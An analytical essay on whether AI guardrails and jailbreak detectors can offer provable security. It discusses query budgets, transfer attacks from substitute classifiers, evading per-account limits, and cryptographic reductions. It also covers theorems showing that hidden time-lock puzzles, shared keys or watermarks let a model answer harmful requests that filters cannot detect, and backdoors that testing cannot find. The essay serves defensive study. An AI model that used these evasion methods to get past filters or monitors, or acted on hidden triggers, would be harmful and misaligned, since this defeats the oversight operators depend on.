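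An attacker can practise on a similar detector almost as effectively as on the real one. After practising on a substitute image detector, Carlini and Wagner had an 84% success rate. At that rate, at least one of two independent attempts would work 97% of the time. Feng and colleagues report a weaker effect for language models. An attack trained on the open model Llama 3 8B succeeded on 72% to 75% of goals against the closed GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts, depending on the judge. That experiment tested the model's own refusals rather than a guardrail and allowed far more than two attempts, but the attacker needed no access to GPT-4.1-mini during training.

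An attacker who cannot download a suitable substitute for the classifier may be able to build one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes model stealing, in which the attacker queries a classifier to train a local clone. Those queries count towards q, but later attempts against the clone do not. A developer who claims security within a query budget therefore also has to test separately whether attacks developed on substitutes rarely transfer to the real classifier. Training an injection detector only on private data may reduce transfer, though separately trained classifiers often learn similar decision boundaries.

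### Who counts the queries

Login systems offer an example of an enforced budget. NIST's digital identity rules allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one login method on one account, after which the system must disable that method. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a random six-digit code has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The limit works because the system counts failures against the targeted account, so switching computers or names doesn't reset the count.

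All users share the same classifier, so the operator can't shut it down after 100 blocked prompts without cutting off everyone. The operator has to count each attacker's queries instead, which requires knowing which queries come from the same person. If the operator bans an account after ten blocked prompts, and each attempt has a 1% chance of a bypass, the attacker succeeds on roughly one account in ten, and 46 accounts are enough for a 99% chance of at least one bypass. Requiring a phone number or identity document makes each account more expensive, but attackers can also buy stolen identities or pay accomplices.

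Similar evasion already happens in distillation, where someone trains a cheaper model on a more capable model's answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) lists quotas, rate limits and monitoring for coordinated activity among the limits on an attacker's queries, but also takes into account the attacker's ability to evade these limits. It cites OpenAI's allegation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek routed queries through third parties to avoid detection.

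Blocked queries should have a separate budget because they draw attention. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) found that existing attacks on image classifiers made many queries that a security system would flag, and redesigned the attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer such queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues in response that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. But limiting only flagged queries still lets attackers make many unflagged ones. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), these stealthy attacks can make millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. Limiting both kinds makes it harder for an attacker to substitute one for the other.

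Another approach is to detect an attack in progress from its pattern of queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed this for image classifiers, because an attacker who searches step by step has to submit many nearly identical images. The system compares each new query with stored past queries, and rejects it or bans the account if it is too similar to one of them. The proposal needs a separate defence against transfer attacks, which are developed on a local copy where the system can't observe them. Some later designs keep a separate store for each account. Another design, Blacklight, keeps a single store for all users because its designers assumed that attackers could easily create many accounts, according to *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023).

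Blacklight reduced the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%, but those attacks were not adapted to it. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) notes that adaptive attackers can adjust their steps to stay below the similarity threshold, and that honest queries sometimes resemble one another by chance. Both problems are probably worse for text. An attacker can reword a request completely, while honest users often edit and resubmit prompts, and companies send thousands of prompts from one template. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines the limits of such defences for language-model services when the operator can't link an attacker's identities.

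A guardrail is more like a biometric login than like a code, because a face or fingerprint reader is also a classifier with a threshold. NIST requires a false match rate of at most one in 10,000, but this applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate the real user. For deliberate imitations, such as a fake fingerprint, it recommends an acceptance rate below 7%. At 7%, at least one of the 100 attempts NIST allows would succeed 99.9% of the time if the attempts were independent. Besides capping attempts, NIST permits biometrics only in combination with a physical device, so an attacker also has to obtain the victim's phone or security key.

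### The budget honest users need

An operator could make q very small by banning accounts after two or three blocked prompts. But honest users also get blocked, and the operator can't reliably tell them from attackers. Libon and colleagues use honest users' needs to choose the attacker's budget. They studied a defence against distillation that deliberately makes a model's answers worse as training material. It also makes the answers less accurate, so an honest user who wants a correct one sometimes has to ask again. Libon and colleagues argue that an attacker has no reason to accept a stricter limit than this user. They therefore set the attacker's budget, which they call the matched-utility budget, to the number of prompts multiplied by the average number of queries an honest user would need to get a correct answer.

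Whether the defence appeared to work depended on the query budget. Its designers had tested it with one query for each of 5,231 maths problems. At the three mildest settings, an attacker with twice as many queries recovered nearly all the accuracy that the defence was meant to remove. At stronger settings, where honest users have to retry more often, the matched-utility budget alone was enough to recover nearly all of it.

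The same reasoning applies to guardrails, but the relevant number is how many times an honest user gets blocked. Suppose a customer sends the example detector 200 harmless requests a day. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it blocks one a day, or 365 a year. An operator that doesn't want to ban this customer within the year must also allow an attacker 365 blocked attempts on one account. If p is 1%, that gives the attacker a 97% chance of a bypass.

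Lowering the threshold doesn't necessarily help. If the detector's scores follow the two bell curves described earlier, and the model answers every prompt that gets through, halving p also doubles the false positive rate. The honest customer then gets 730 blocks a year, the fair budget doubles too, and the attacker's chance of success is still 97%. A better classifier, with a false positive rate of 0.05% at the original p, would block the customer about 36 times a year and reduce the attacker's chance within that budget to about 31%. Fewer false positives therefore improve security, because the operator can ban attackers sooner.

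Human review can loosen this link between the two budgets. A reviewer may reset the counter for a customer whose blocked requests are about ordinary chemistry homework, while five disguised requests for the same weapon would justify a ban. But reviewing costs money, and when attacks are rare, most blocked requests are harmless.

### When the claim is enforceable

An operator can enforce "secure for q queries" if it can attribute queries to people who can't easily return under another name, and can stop each of them at q. The operator also has to show that attackers can't get around the limit by practicing on substitute guardrails, and q has to be high enough for legitimate use. A hospital that runs an assistant for 500 identified employees, with a guardrail it has never released, could come close to meeting these conditions. But employees might work together, so a claim about the whole staff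 would have to cover 500q queries.

The developer of a public chatbot with free accounts can limit queries per account but not per attacker. If there is evidence for the bound, the developer can claim that an attacker who makes q queries from one account has at most probability ε of success, and should also state what it takes to get another account. The developer of a downloadable guardrail can't limit queries at all, and has to assume that the attacker makes as many as the running time t allows.

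Attackers' attempts accumulate for as long as a guardrail stays in service, because retraining it, unlike replacing a cryptographic key, does not reliably make what they have learned useless. They can also share what they find. A thousand people who make 100 attempts each and publish their results amount to one attacker with 100,000 queries, even if none of them exceeded their individual query limit.

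## Whether a hard problem can stand behind a detector

A query limit protects a guardrail only if attackers who stay within it usually fail. Attack studies alone can't establish that they do. To argue that every attacker in a class fails, cryptographers use a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem believed to be hard.

### A reduction to factoring

In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin described a public-key system with an unusually simple reduction. The owner picks two large random primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. Anyone can then encrypt a number x by computing y = x² mod N, the remainder when x² is divided by N. An eavesdropper who wants x has to find a square root of y modulo N. This is easy with the two primes, but nobody knows a fast way to do it without them.

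Suppose an attacker A has nevertheless found one. Then anyone can use A to factor N:

1. Choose x at random and compute y = x² mod N.
2. Give y to A, who returns some z with z² = y mod N.
3. Compute the greatest common divisor of x − z and N.

N divides x² − z², which equals (x − z)(x + z). Almost every such y has four square roots, and A's answer doesn't depend on which of them we started from. If A returns x or N − x, step 3 produces no factor. If A returns either of the other two, one prime divides x − z and the other divides x + z, so step 3 produces a factor. For example, if N = 77 and x = 9, then y = 81 mod 77 = 4. If A returns 2, then 9 − 2 = 7, which is a factor of 77.

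If A succeeds with probability ε, this procedure factors N with probability about ε/2 in barely more time than A takes. So if nobody can factor N in that time with probability above one in a million, nobody can find the square roots with probability above about two in a million. Guardrails lack this kind of upper bound on ε.

The bound holds only for the game in the proof, where the owner does not help the attacker. An attacker who can persuade the owner to compute square roots of chosen numbers can factor N by running the same three steps with the owner in place of A.

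The reduction shows that anyone who could break Rabin's system could also factor large numbers quickly. Mathematicians have failed to find a fast way to factor for centuries, and their failure is evidence that the system is secure, even though most of them weren't studying it. A failed attack on a guardrail is evidence only about that guardrail. Rabin's system could still be broken if someone finds a fast factoring method for ordinary computers or builds a large enough quantum computer.

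Cryptographers also trust some systems without a reduction, such as AES, the standard block cipher, because decades of public attacks have failed. That kind of trust is harder to justify for a guardrail. AES has not changed since the US government adopted it in 2001, and many people have tried to break it because much of the world's data depends on it. Developers keep retraining guardrails, and the record of published defences gives little reason to assume that a new one will hold.

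### Why training leaves no place for the problem

In Rabin's system, the number to be factored, N, is also the public key, so a reduction can give the attacker any N without the attacker seeing anything unusual. A reduction for a guardrail would similarly have to build a hard problem into the guardrail, so that a bypass reveals the solution. But a guardrail's weights come from fitting examples, and nobody knows how to put a number to be factored into them. No studied problem is known to become easy when someone fools a learned detector.

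For some neural networks (the worst case), finding an input that produces a chosen output can be extremely hard. Cryptographers, however, need a problem that is hard for nearly every key the system generates, as factoring seems to be for products of two large random primes. Trained networks evidently don't meet this standard, since attackers routinely fool them.

The soundness theorem of Villa and colleagues is also a reduction, but its guarantee depends on another learned system, either the guardrail or the model behind it, rather than on a studied hard problem.

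A hard problem is relevant only if bypasses exist and the developer hopes they are too hard to find. If no bypasses exist within the limits of the claim, more computing power won't help the attacker, and the developer instead needs a certificate that none exist.

### A classifier protected by signatures

In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019), Garg, Jha and colleagues asked whether a classifier can be safe because attackers lack the computing power to find inputs that fool it. In their game, the challenger trains a classifier and gives the attacker a test input with its correct label. The attacker may query the classifier and change a limited number of bits of the input. The attacker wins if the classifier mislabels the changed input and does not reject it as tampered with.

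Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that small changes to the input can fool, and add digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret signing key can compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. In their modified task, every input comes with a signature and the public key for checking it. The new classifier rejects any input whose signature is invalid and passes the rest to the old classifier.

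An attacker could change the signature alone, but the input and its label would stay the same. To change the input, the attacker would have to forge a signature for the new version. The attacker could also try to substitute a public key whose signing key they know. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues encode the public key with an error-correcting code, so that replacing it would take more changes than the game allows.

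Suppose the old classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary inputs and attackers can fool it on 90%. Unless they can forge signatures, attackers with realistic computing power can fool the new classifier on practically no more than 5%. Attackers with unlimited computing power can try every signature, so they still succeed on about 90%. Security against realistic attackers is thus reduced to the difficulty of a studied problem, which is what a guardrail developer would want.

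This protection comes entirely from the signatures. The learned part of the classifier contributes nothing and is as easy to fool as before. Ordinary photographs and prompts don't come with such signatures. The protection also depends on the limit on changes, because each example in the final construction has its own fresh pair of keys, so anyone can create a valid example from scratch. A user who writes a jailbreak could generate a new pair of keys and sign the jailbreak with them.

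Garg and colleagues also built a task in which the classifier is not allowed to reject any input. Attackers with realistic computing power almost never fool the classifier, while those with unlimited computing power reduce its accuracy to about that of guessing between two labels. This construction relies on repeated signatures and, unlike the first, can't be added to an arbitrary task. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect classifiers for natural tasks such as recognising images.

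In the opposite direction, they proved that if attackers with unlimited computing power do noticeably better than efficient ones against a classifier, and inputs for its task can be generated efficiently, then one can also efficiently generate logical puzzles that almost always have a solution, though no efficient algorithm can find it. Cryptography is built on puzzles like this. So a developer who believes that a guardrail has bypasses but that nobody can feasibly find them is more or less claiming that training accidentally produced a source of such puzzles. The theorem covers small changes to inputs in ever larger versions of a task, so it doesn't strictly apply to a single product, but it is a good reason to be sceptical of that claim.

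### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

A reduction can also show that a defence would be hard to build. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considered image detectors that either label a picture or reject it. Such a detector is robust at distance ε for a picture x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or gives the correct label. Tramèr showed how to turn this detector into a classifier that must always answer and is robust at distance ε/2. Given a possibly altered picture x̂, the classifier does the following:

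1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any picture x′ within distance ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and use the label of x′.

Suppose x̂ is an altered version of x within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is in range and the detector accepts it. Any x′ the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within ε of x, so the classifier's answer is right. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

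The classifier is impractical because nobody knows how to do the search both efficiently and reliably. But it needs no training data beyond the detector's, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust image classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. Readers should therefore be as sceptical of a claim about a detector at distance ε as they would be of the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

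Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors. The accuracy that each one implied was at least

1 − (false positive rate + miss rate + error rate on ordinary pictures)

One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed false positive rate of 20%, a miss rate of 19% and an error rate of 5%. Its designers allowed changes of up to 4, measured as straight-line distance between lists of pixel values. Subtracting the three rates from 100% leaves 56%, so if their claim were true, the slow classifier would be 56% accurate against changes of up to 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of was 10% accurate against changes of that size. For handwritten digits, the same designers allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest picture of a different digit, so no detector could have justified their claim.

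Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any known, although none of their designers had claimed to have one. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks. But passing the check doesn't show that a detector works. The Odds are Odd passed because its implied accuracy of 66% was below the best classifier's 79%, yet an adaptive attack reduced its detection rate to zero.

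Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Results for defences with mathematical certificates closely match the two theorems. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a separately designed detector had 37% at 8/255.

Designers have failed to solve the hard problem in this reduction, so the reduction is a reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. It works for any measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, including the number of words changed in a text. A detector that handles every change of up to ten words would therefore yield a slow classifier that withstands changes of up to five. But Tramèr's theorem doesn't cover jailbreaks written from scratch, because they don't have to stay close to any existing text.

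### Detecting an attack or repairing the answer

A system could try to answer a suspicious prompt safely instead of blocking it. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares the two approaches in a game. A trainer publishes a model and may keep some information private. The attacker studies the model and submits a batch of inputs. In detection, the defender either flags the batch or accepts the published model's answers. In mitigation, the defender may also supply different answers. Either defence succeeds if the defender flags the batch or nearly all the final answers are correct, but the defender must rarely flag ordinary inputs.

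For classification, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns the published model's answers along with its flag. A mitigator becomes a detector if it compares its answers with the model's and flags the batch when too many differ. Each input has only one correct label, so when the two answers differ, at least one is wrong. This comparison fails for generated text, because two good models will usually give different answers to the same prompt.

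Gluch and Goldwasser proved that for some generative tasks mitigation is possible and detection is not. In their example, every input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or higher. Producing a high-level input requires information from many training examples. Half of all inputs are encrypted in a way that hides their level but still lets a model compute an answer.

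The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers. If the model learned from K examples, about √K rounds produce an input that is too hard for it. The attacker then submits an encrypted version of that input. The detector can't distinguish this version from an ordinary encrypted input without breaking the encryption, even if the detector has seen far more examples than the model. A mitigator can draw about √K new examples after the attack arrives and answer with a slightly stronger model that the attacker has never seen.

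Here encryption protects the attacker from the detector. The task is highly artificial, and the impossibility result doesn't apply to ordinary conversation. The construction still shows how a defender can gain by holding something in reserve until the attacker has committed to an input. A guardrail that only blocks can't use a stronger model in this way.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, also uses cryptography on the attacker's side. It shows how a dishonest trainer can add a hidden signature check to a classifier, then make the classifier get any input wrong by slightly changing the input to embed a signature. Someone who can only query the classifier can't find this backdoor without breaking the signature scheme, so a company that buys access to a guardrail can't rule out a backdoor by testing the guardrail. *Oblivious Defense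 in ML Models*, by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025), gives ways to remove backdoors without detecting them. These methods are for tasks in which the correct answer follows a simple formula, such as a linear one, and nobody has such a formula for harm.

### Secret keys and random bits

Ciphers get their security from secret keys, so a designer might try giving a detector a secret key too. The key could be a hidden instruction to a language model acting as the guardrail, a random choice among several classifiers, or random bits used to alter the input before the detector processes it.

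Suppose the attacker knows everything except the key k. Before making any queries, the attacker's best chance of success with one input is

maximum over x of Pr[ x is a bypass when the key is k ]

where the probability is over the random choice of k. The number of possible keys doesn't appear in this formula. A detector with 2¹²⁸ keys offers almost no protection if one prompt gets past it under nearly all of them. Carlini and Wagner usually fooled a detector without its weights, and DataSentinel failed even though its key stayed secret.

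Queries further weaken a detector whose key stays the same. An authentication scheme can withstand a great many queries because the tags on old messages reveal practically nothing about the tag on a new one. For standard schemes, cryptographers have a reduction showing that anyone who could forge tags could also distinguish the underlying cipher from a random function. A useful detector can't be so unpredictable because it has to treat similar prompts alike, or it would miss reworded harmful requests. Each verdict therefore gives the attacker information about other prompts.

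The designer could draw a new key for every query, so that the attacker learns little about the next key. But the attacker can resubmit the same prompt until the designer draws a key under which the detector misses it.

Tramèr leaves open whether randomness at decision time can make classifiers more robust, and notes that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate. Randomised smoothing comes with a proof, but the proof doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret.

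### A detector with 3,072 secret bits

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) describes an image detector that combines secret bits with theorems. The detector converts each colour value to a whole number and rounds it up or down to a neighbouring prime, depending on a secret bit for that value. For example, 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is either 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares the picture's nearest neighbours among the rounded pictures with its nearest neighbours in an image classifier's internal representation. It flags the picture if the two neighbourhoods differ in the way typical of altered pictures.

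On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 95% accurate against 12 of 13 standard attacks. Kaul and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits, and optimised their pictures against a probability distribution over the possible bits. Detection fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values and one secret bit for each, which is too many to guess, but these attackers had some success without guessing them.

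The theorems don't show that such an attack would solve a hard problem. Kaul and colleagues call the rounding "cryptographically inspired", but anyone can list the primes it uses. Their proofs rest on geometric assumptions, for instance about how much small changes affect the internal representation. Under these assumptions, the mismatch between neighbourhoods differs between ordinary and altered pictures by at least a margin τ, with high probability. But τ can be zero, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The adaptive attackers tried to reduce this mismatch. Kaul and colleagues describe their guarantees as local and dependent on explicit assumptions.

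Tramèr's check also suggests caution about the headline results. Against AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, the detector was 97.9% accurate. If this means a false positive rate and a miss rate of about 2% each, the image classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary pictures, and the result holds for every attack at ε = 8/255, then the detector implies a slow classifier with 91% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best one in Tramèr's comparison. It is more likely that a stronger attack would lower the detector's accuracy, as the adaptive attacks already have.

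### What a useful reduction would need

The table shows what each reduction would turn a success into, and what follows for a defender.

| Source | Success at this | Would also give | Consequence for a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabin | Finding square roots modulo N | The factors of N | Reason to trust the cipher |
| Garg and colleagues | Fooling the classifier with few changes | A forged signature | Reason to trust it, if inputs come signed |
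| Tramèr | Building a robust detector | A slow robust classifier | Reason to doubt claims about detectors |
| Gluch and Goldwasser | Detecting the attack in their task | A break of the encryption | Detection fails for that task |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Finding the backdoor through queries | A forged signature | Testing can't rule out a backdoor |

A guardrail developer needs a reduction that turns any bypass into a solution to a hard problem that many people have tried to solve. The reduction would have to cover attackers who write the whole prompt. It would also have to be efficient, with stated losses in running time and success probability. If the conversion took a million years, bypasses could be easy to find even though the problem was hard.

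A way to verify successful attacks would also help. Garg and colleagues point out that if a program can efficiently run the challenger's side of their game, anyone who claims a break can prove it by playing and winning. Guardrail developers have no program that reliably decides whether an answer is harmful, although for some prompt injections they can check for a planted marker instead.

A deeper difficulty is that honest users of a public chatbot have the same access and information as jailbreakers, whereas cryptography usually gives honest users something that attackers lack, such as a key. Honest users must be able to get inputs past the guardrail easily, so the hard task would have to be finding an input that both passes and produces harm. Nobody has connected that task to a studied problem.

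A security proof based on a hard problem is more promising for prompt injection, because the user can hold a signing key that the author of a malicious web page does not have. For a system that acts only on signed instructions, one could prove that a successful attack requires forging a signature. That proof would cover the signature check, but not a classifier that looks for attacks in unsigned text.

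## Proofs that some harmful prompts cannot be filtered

Cryptographers have found computationally hard problems that can hide an attack from a guardrail, though nobody has found one that attackers must solve to get past a guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The main proof relies on time-lock puzzles.

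### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle hides a message from everyone, including its intended reader, until someone has done a set amount of computing. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed the best-known one in 1996. Its creator multiplies two large secret primes, p and q, to get N, and publishes N, a random number r and a number of steps t. The solution is

r^(2^t) mod N

Anyone can compute r^(2^t) mod N by starting with r and repeatedly squaring modulo N, t times in all. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so extra processors don't help. The creator knows the primes p and q, and can compute the value faster by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

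For example, if N = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, someone who doesn't know the primes needs ten squarings to reach the solution, 16. The creator, who knows them, can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 4, its remainder when divided by 6 × 10 = 60, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With a 2,048-bit N and a billion steps, the creator needs a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion.

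In the formal definition, a puzzle is quick to create even when t is huge, and solving it takes about t steps. For some constant c below 1, an attacker limited to t^c sequential steps can't do noticeably better than guessing which of two possible solutions a puzzle contains, even with a great many processors. Nobody has proved that the 1996 puzzle meets this definition, but decades of experience suggest that it does.

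### The theorem and its proof

The theorem is about input filters that can't read the model's weights or activations, although their developers may query the model while training them. Let G be a source of innocent prompts, such as a program that imitates ordinary users, and let t be roughly the model's running time per token. For every model M and every sufficiently varied G, there exist a model M′ and a source of harmful prompts G′ such that:

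1. G′ can turn any request from a set of harmful requests into a prompt that M′ answers as M would answer the original request.
2. M′ almost always answers prompts from G exactly as M would.
3. If the 1996 puzzle is secure, no filter that runs in far fewer than t^c steps can tell prompts from G′ and prompts from G apart with more than a small advantage.

The same M′ and G′ defeat every fast filter, even one whose designer knows exactly how both work. A fast filter that blocks 0.5% of the prompts from G will therefore block barely more than 0.5% of those from G′. To block all the prompts from G′, it would have to block nearly all the prompts from G as well.

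The proof relies on language models picking each token partly at random. Ball and colleagues designed a way to generate text that leaves the probability of each possible text practically unchanged but lets anyone with a copy of G recover the random bits used to generate it. G′ encrypts the harmful request using the solution to a time-lock puzzle as the key, disguises the puzzle and the encrypted request as random bits, and uses those bits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. If the result is a harmful request, M′ answers it. Otherwise it answers the visible prompt.

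A filter that could tell G′ from G could also tell a disguised puzzle from random bits without doing the computation needed to solve it, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure. This is a reduction like Rabin's, except that the hard problem protects the attacker. The proof requires varied prompts because the puzzle has to fit into their randomness. A source with only 1,000 equally likely prompts provides about ten random bits, and a puzzle needs thousands.

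The formal result is somewhat weaker than the usual cryptographic standard, which requires the filter's advantage to shrink faster than every power of 1/λ, where λ is the security parameter. Here the advantage shrinks only like some power of 1/λ. The proof also works only for the 1996 time-lock puzzle, which a large quantum computer would break. Newer puzzles may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to them.

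### Shared keys, output filters and rewritten prompts

Two variants of the theorem also cover filters with more computing power than the model. If M′ and the attacker share a secret key, the attacker can encrypt the request with that key instead of using a puzzle, and no polynomial-time filter can detect the resulting prompt. If M′ has a public key, attackers can encrypt with that instead, even though the filter knows it too. Both variants assume that someone has built a key into the model to help attackers.

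Ball and colleagues proved a limit on output filters, which see the answer as well as the prompt. For every model M, they constructed a model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that H′ rates the outputs of M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from safe outputs of M. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. M′ hides a puzzle in its output that the filter does not have enough time to solve, and H′ depends on the solution. Villa and colleagues, who restate this theorem in their own formalism, point out that H′ depends only on the output, whereas the filter also sees the prompt.

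H′ serves as a harm predicate, but nobody can compute it quickly. It represents what eventually happens when someone acts on the output. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complicated business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect output filters to miss weapon instructions in plain English.

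A filter that rewords each prompt before passing it on would defeat the time-lock construction, because M′ recovers the hidden bits from the exact wording. Ball and colleagues therefore proved a separate result using watermarks, which are hidden patterns that let someone with a secret key recognise a model's text. The attacker puts a watermark in the prompt, and M′ gives a harmful answer whenever it detects one. If the watermark survives every edit the filter is allowed to make, the filter has to either block the prompt or let the attack through. No known watermark survives all rewriting, so the result doesn't cover a filter that can reword prompts freely.

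| What the filter does | Must it be much faster than the model? | What the model must do | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks prompts | Yes | Find and solve hidden puzzles | The 1996 puzzle is secure |
| Blocks prompts | No | Share a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist |
| Blocks prompts | No | Have a public key and obey requests encrypted with it | Public-key encryption exists |
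| Blocks answers | No | Hide puzzles in answers whose harm is very slow to compute | The 1996 puzzle is secure |
| Rewrites or blocks prompts | No | Share a secret key with the attacker | An undetectable watermark survives the filter's edits |

### Whether deployed models are like this

The theorems show that models like M′ exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on a class that Gluch taught at MIT, states that the main theorem does not show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. M′ is a new model built around M. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) therefore overstates the result by extending it to every filter-based system and all future technology.

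Ball and colleagues anticipate the objection that M′ is contrived in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), the version they presented at ICLR. They argue that an outsider who can't inspect a model needs a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample is enough. They also stress that any user can trigger M′ without sharing a secret with it. This is a good argument for a regulator, or for a company that buys a model from a supplier it doesn't trust. It has less force for a developer who trained the model and has no reason to think it solves hidden puzzles.

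They also argue that contrived flaws have foreshadowed real attacks. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case. That is a fair reason to take the theorem seriously, although one example doesn't show how many contrived flaws never led to attacks.

In October 2025 Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, inspired by the theorem, got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by writing requests in a form that the model could work out but the filter could not. The attack shows that a difference in computing power between filter and model matters in practice. It used no actual cryptography, Fairoze told Quanta Magazine, so a developer might stop it with a somewhat more capable input filter, or with an output filter that reads the answer. Ball and colleagues' own small experiments, in which two open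 filters missed many published jailbreaks, are weaker evidence because ordinary mistakes could explain most of the misses.

### How much weaker the filter has to be

Ball and colleagues don't give a value for c. If a model takes a trillion steps per token and c is 0.5, the theorem covers only filters that take far fewer than a million steps. If c is 0.9, the limit is about 60 billion steps, or a sixteenth of the number the model takes. The theorem describes how the limit grows with t, so these figures are only a rough guide to any one product.

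Ball and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic because Llama Guard 4 has about 12 billion weights and leading models have many more. However, the theorem depends on the number of sequential steps. A language model does most of the computation for each token in parallel, and performs long sequential calculations mainly by writing out intermediate steps. A small guardrail that reasons at length may therefore take more sequential steps than a large model that answers immediately.

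Most guardrails do have to decide quickly. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) builds on the theorem and assumes that external filters cannot follow long chains of reasoning, because developers design them to run fast and use little compute. A developer could give the filter more compute, but sending only suspicious prompts to a slower classifier, as Kramár and colleagues do with uncertain ones, would not be enough, because a fast first stage could not distinguish a prompt from G′ from an innocent one.

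The main theorem doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model, but Marinov and Fitzgerald argue that such a filter would be unattractive. If it were trustworthy and equally capable, the developer could use it in place of the model, and making it trustworthy would be as hard as making the model trustworthy. They add that attackers might fool it too. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must invest at least as much in safety as in capability, but their theorem shows only that a much weaker filter fails for some models. It doesn't show that every model needs an equally powerful filter, or that such a filter would be enough.

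### Classifiers that read activations

The theorem doesn't cover probes, because they have access to the results of the model's computation. After M′ decrypts a harmful request, it runs M on that request, so a probe that detects the request when a user types it openly should also detect it here. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to a model's internals, and recommend giving it to government auditors. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues, on practical grounds, for reading internal states, because external guard models have no access to what happens inside the model they protect.

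The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tested reads activations only from the prompt. Those activations may look harmless if the model works out the real request later, while writing its reasoning. To catch such a request, the probe would have to keep reading activations as the model writes.

The theorem doesn't show that probes are secure either. Someone who built a malicious model could try to disguise its internal workings. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Christiano and colleagues that some classes of programs can't be defended against planted backdoors if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that two that do the same thing become impossible to tell apart. Critics object that ordinary training would not invent this technique by accident, though the 2026 paper hypothesises that safety training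 can have a similar effect. The objection seems right for encryption-like scrambling, but Carlini and Wagner didn't need such scrambling to fool a detector that read an image classifier's inner layers.

### Testing a model from outside

A company that can't inspect a model might run tests to find out whether it resembles M′. A tester who knew the design could trigger the time-lock version directly, but not the version with a shared secret key. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how little such tests may reveal about a model that behaves safely unless a hidden trigger is present.

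Let u be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, v the share in real use, and L the difference that the trigger makes to average harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. After n random tests, every method of estimating the harm in real use has a worst-case average error of at least

(v·L/4) · (1 − u)ⁿ

Suppose the trigger appears in 0.1% of test inputs and 50% of real ones, and always causes harm, which never occurs without it. After 100 tests, the error is at least 11 percentage points. Running 2,996 tests gives a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

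Srivastava shows that testers can't improve their chance of hitting the trigger by choosing each input based on earlier results if the trigger is scattered evenly enough over all possible inputs. The minimum error is then (u·L/4)·(1 − n·u), which is only about 0.02 percentage points in the same example, because a trigger scattered this way is, on average, just as rare in real use as in tests.

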